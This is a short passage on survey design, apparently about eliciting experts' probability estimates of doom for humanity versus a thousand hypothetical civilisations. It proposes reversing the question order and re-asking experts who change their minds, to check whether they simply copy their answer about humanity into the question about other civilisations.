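| 50% | 500 | 420 to 580 | Each builder's fate depends mostly on local luck |

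A respondent thinks doom is general if their whole range for the thousand civilisations lies above 500, whatever they say about humanity.

Many people might copy their answer about humanity into the question about other civilisations. To detect this, researchers could reverse the question order for half the respondents and ask everyone what makes humanity typical or unusual. They could also repeat both questions when an expert changes their mind. If Dalrymple's estimate for humanity had fallen by 40 points but his estimate for the thousand civilisations had barely moved, his reasons would be mostly specific to humanity.
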